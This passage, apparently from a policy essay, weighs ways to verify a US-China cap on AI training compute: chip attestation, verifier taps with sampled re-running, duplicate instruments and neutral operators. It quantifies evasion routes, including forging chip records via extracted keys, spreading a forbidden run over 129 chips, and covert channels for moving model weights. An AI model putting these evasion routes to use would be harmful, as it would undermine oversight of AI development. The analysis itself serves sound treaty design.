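The whole data centre could finish a forbidden run in about 28 hours, using 1.3 percent of the 900,000 chip-days it has available over a 90-day quarter. The company could also finish the run within the quarter by setting aside 129 chips. A cluster of 16 chips, the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would need about two years.

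In **an opened American design**, Nvidia publishes the firmware for a counter inside each chip, and every chip signs a record of the operations it performed and the model they served. The counter is precise enough because it doesn't have to estimate anything from outside the chip. If the chips were in western China, engineers could sign false records for a forbidden run after extracting the keys of only 129 of them. Beijing would still worry about hidden functions and updates. If the same chips were in Texas, an American agency with access to the root key could certify false records for all 10,000.

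**Taps supplied by the verifier, with re-running.** The company declares what the data centre did in each of the quarter's 129,600 minutes. If it spent 28 hours on a forbidden run and invented records for that time, 1.3 percent of the records are false. Inspectors who re-run 230 random minutes have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one with a false record. On a trusted cluster of 500 chips, each minute takes 20 minutes to repeat, so the check takes a little over three days. This assumes that the trusted chips work as efficiently as the company's and that the inspectors recognise a false record.

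A cleverer cheat would use the 129 chips all quarter. The record of every minute would then be slightly false, because the declared work would need only 9,871 of the 10,000 chips. Repeating a minute of the declared work would show that the data centre could have finished it about 0.8 seconds sooner, which is easy to explain as ordinary inefficiency. Taps inside the building might still catch the 129 chips exchanging undeclared data. Taps at the boundary would only make it hard to remove the finished model. Sending out a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters through a hidden channel of 1,000 bits per second would take 25 years.

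Here Washington has to trust that every relevant cable has a tap, and Beijing that the American boxes contain no transmitter.

**Duplicate instruments.** American and Chinese taps hash the same traffic, and each government has its own computer in the evaluation room. China therefore can't forge the American record, and the American tap can't send extra data along its cable unnoticed. Duplication doesn't improve the sample, so inspectors still have a 95 percent chance of catching the concentrated 28-hour run, and the cheat with 129 chips is as hard to catch as before.

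Duplicate power meters would help less. Two physical measurements never agree exactly, as matching hashes do, so the parties would have to set a tolerance. If they accepted differences of 2 percent, the meters could miss a run that used 1.3 percent of the power. Inspectors need this precision only because the cap is so low. With a cap of 10^26 operations, the forbidden run would take more than the data centre's whole capacity for the quarter.

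### What each option leaves to trust

| Option | Designs and makes | Runs | Inspects | Host must trust that | Verifier must trust that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened American design | Nvidia and its suppliers | Chip owner, with Nvidia's updates | Chinese engineers, afterwards | No hidden function escaped the search | Nobody has extracted or misused a key |
| FlexHEG | Open design, monitored factories | Chip owner, under agreed rules | All parties | Other states cannot disable the chips | The casing resists a government |
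| Verifier's taps and re-running | Verifier | Verifier, with the host watching | Host, before use and by sample | The boxes contain no transmitter | Every relevant cable has a tap |
| Duplicate instruments | Each side, separately | Both, side by side | Both check wiring and simple parts | The other side's box has no second way out | No cable bypasses the instruments |
| Joint design | Both, or one under supervision | As the treaty decides | Both, and outsiders | The partner planted no spying function | The partner planted no way to feign compliance |
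| Neutral operator | Any of the above | Third party | Both | The operator leaks nothing | The operator is honest and competent |

One country can do much of the work before negotiations start, but how much of it stays useful depends on the option. If the United States finished a secure attestation system alone, China could use the published code and test results but would have to repeat the chip inspection. For FlexHEG, research on casings and on ways to break into them would still be useful. A stock of finished guarantee processors probably would not be, because China would not have watched them being made.

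American pilots with taps would help whether the two sides used the verifier's taps or duplicate instruments. They can show how often honest systems raise alarms, which algorithms tolerate rounding differences and how many samples inspectors need. To use duplicates, the two sides would have to agree on a message format and a hash function, and each could then build its own box. China would need engineers who had done similar work, so an American programme would do more to make duplicates possible if it published its failures than if it kept them classified.

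Joint design would benefit least from a finished American product, because China would be reviewing decisions the United States had already made. Early work on what an instrument should determine, and on known attacks, would save time without settling the design. A neutral operator could take over training manuals, test equipment and procedures for handling false alarms.

None of these options should reuse existing signing keys, because copies of them may exist. Each side would have to generate new keys under the other's supervision.
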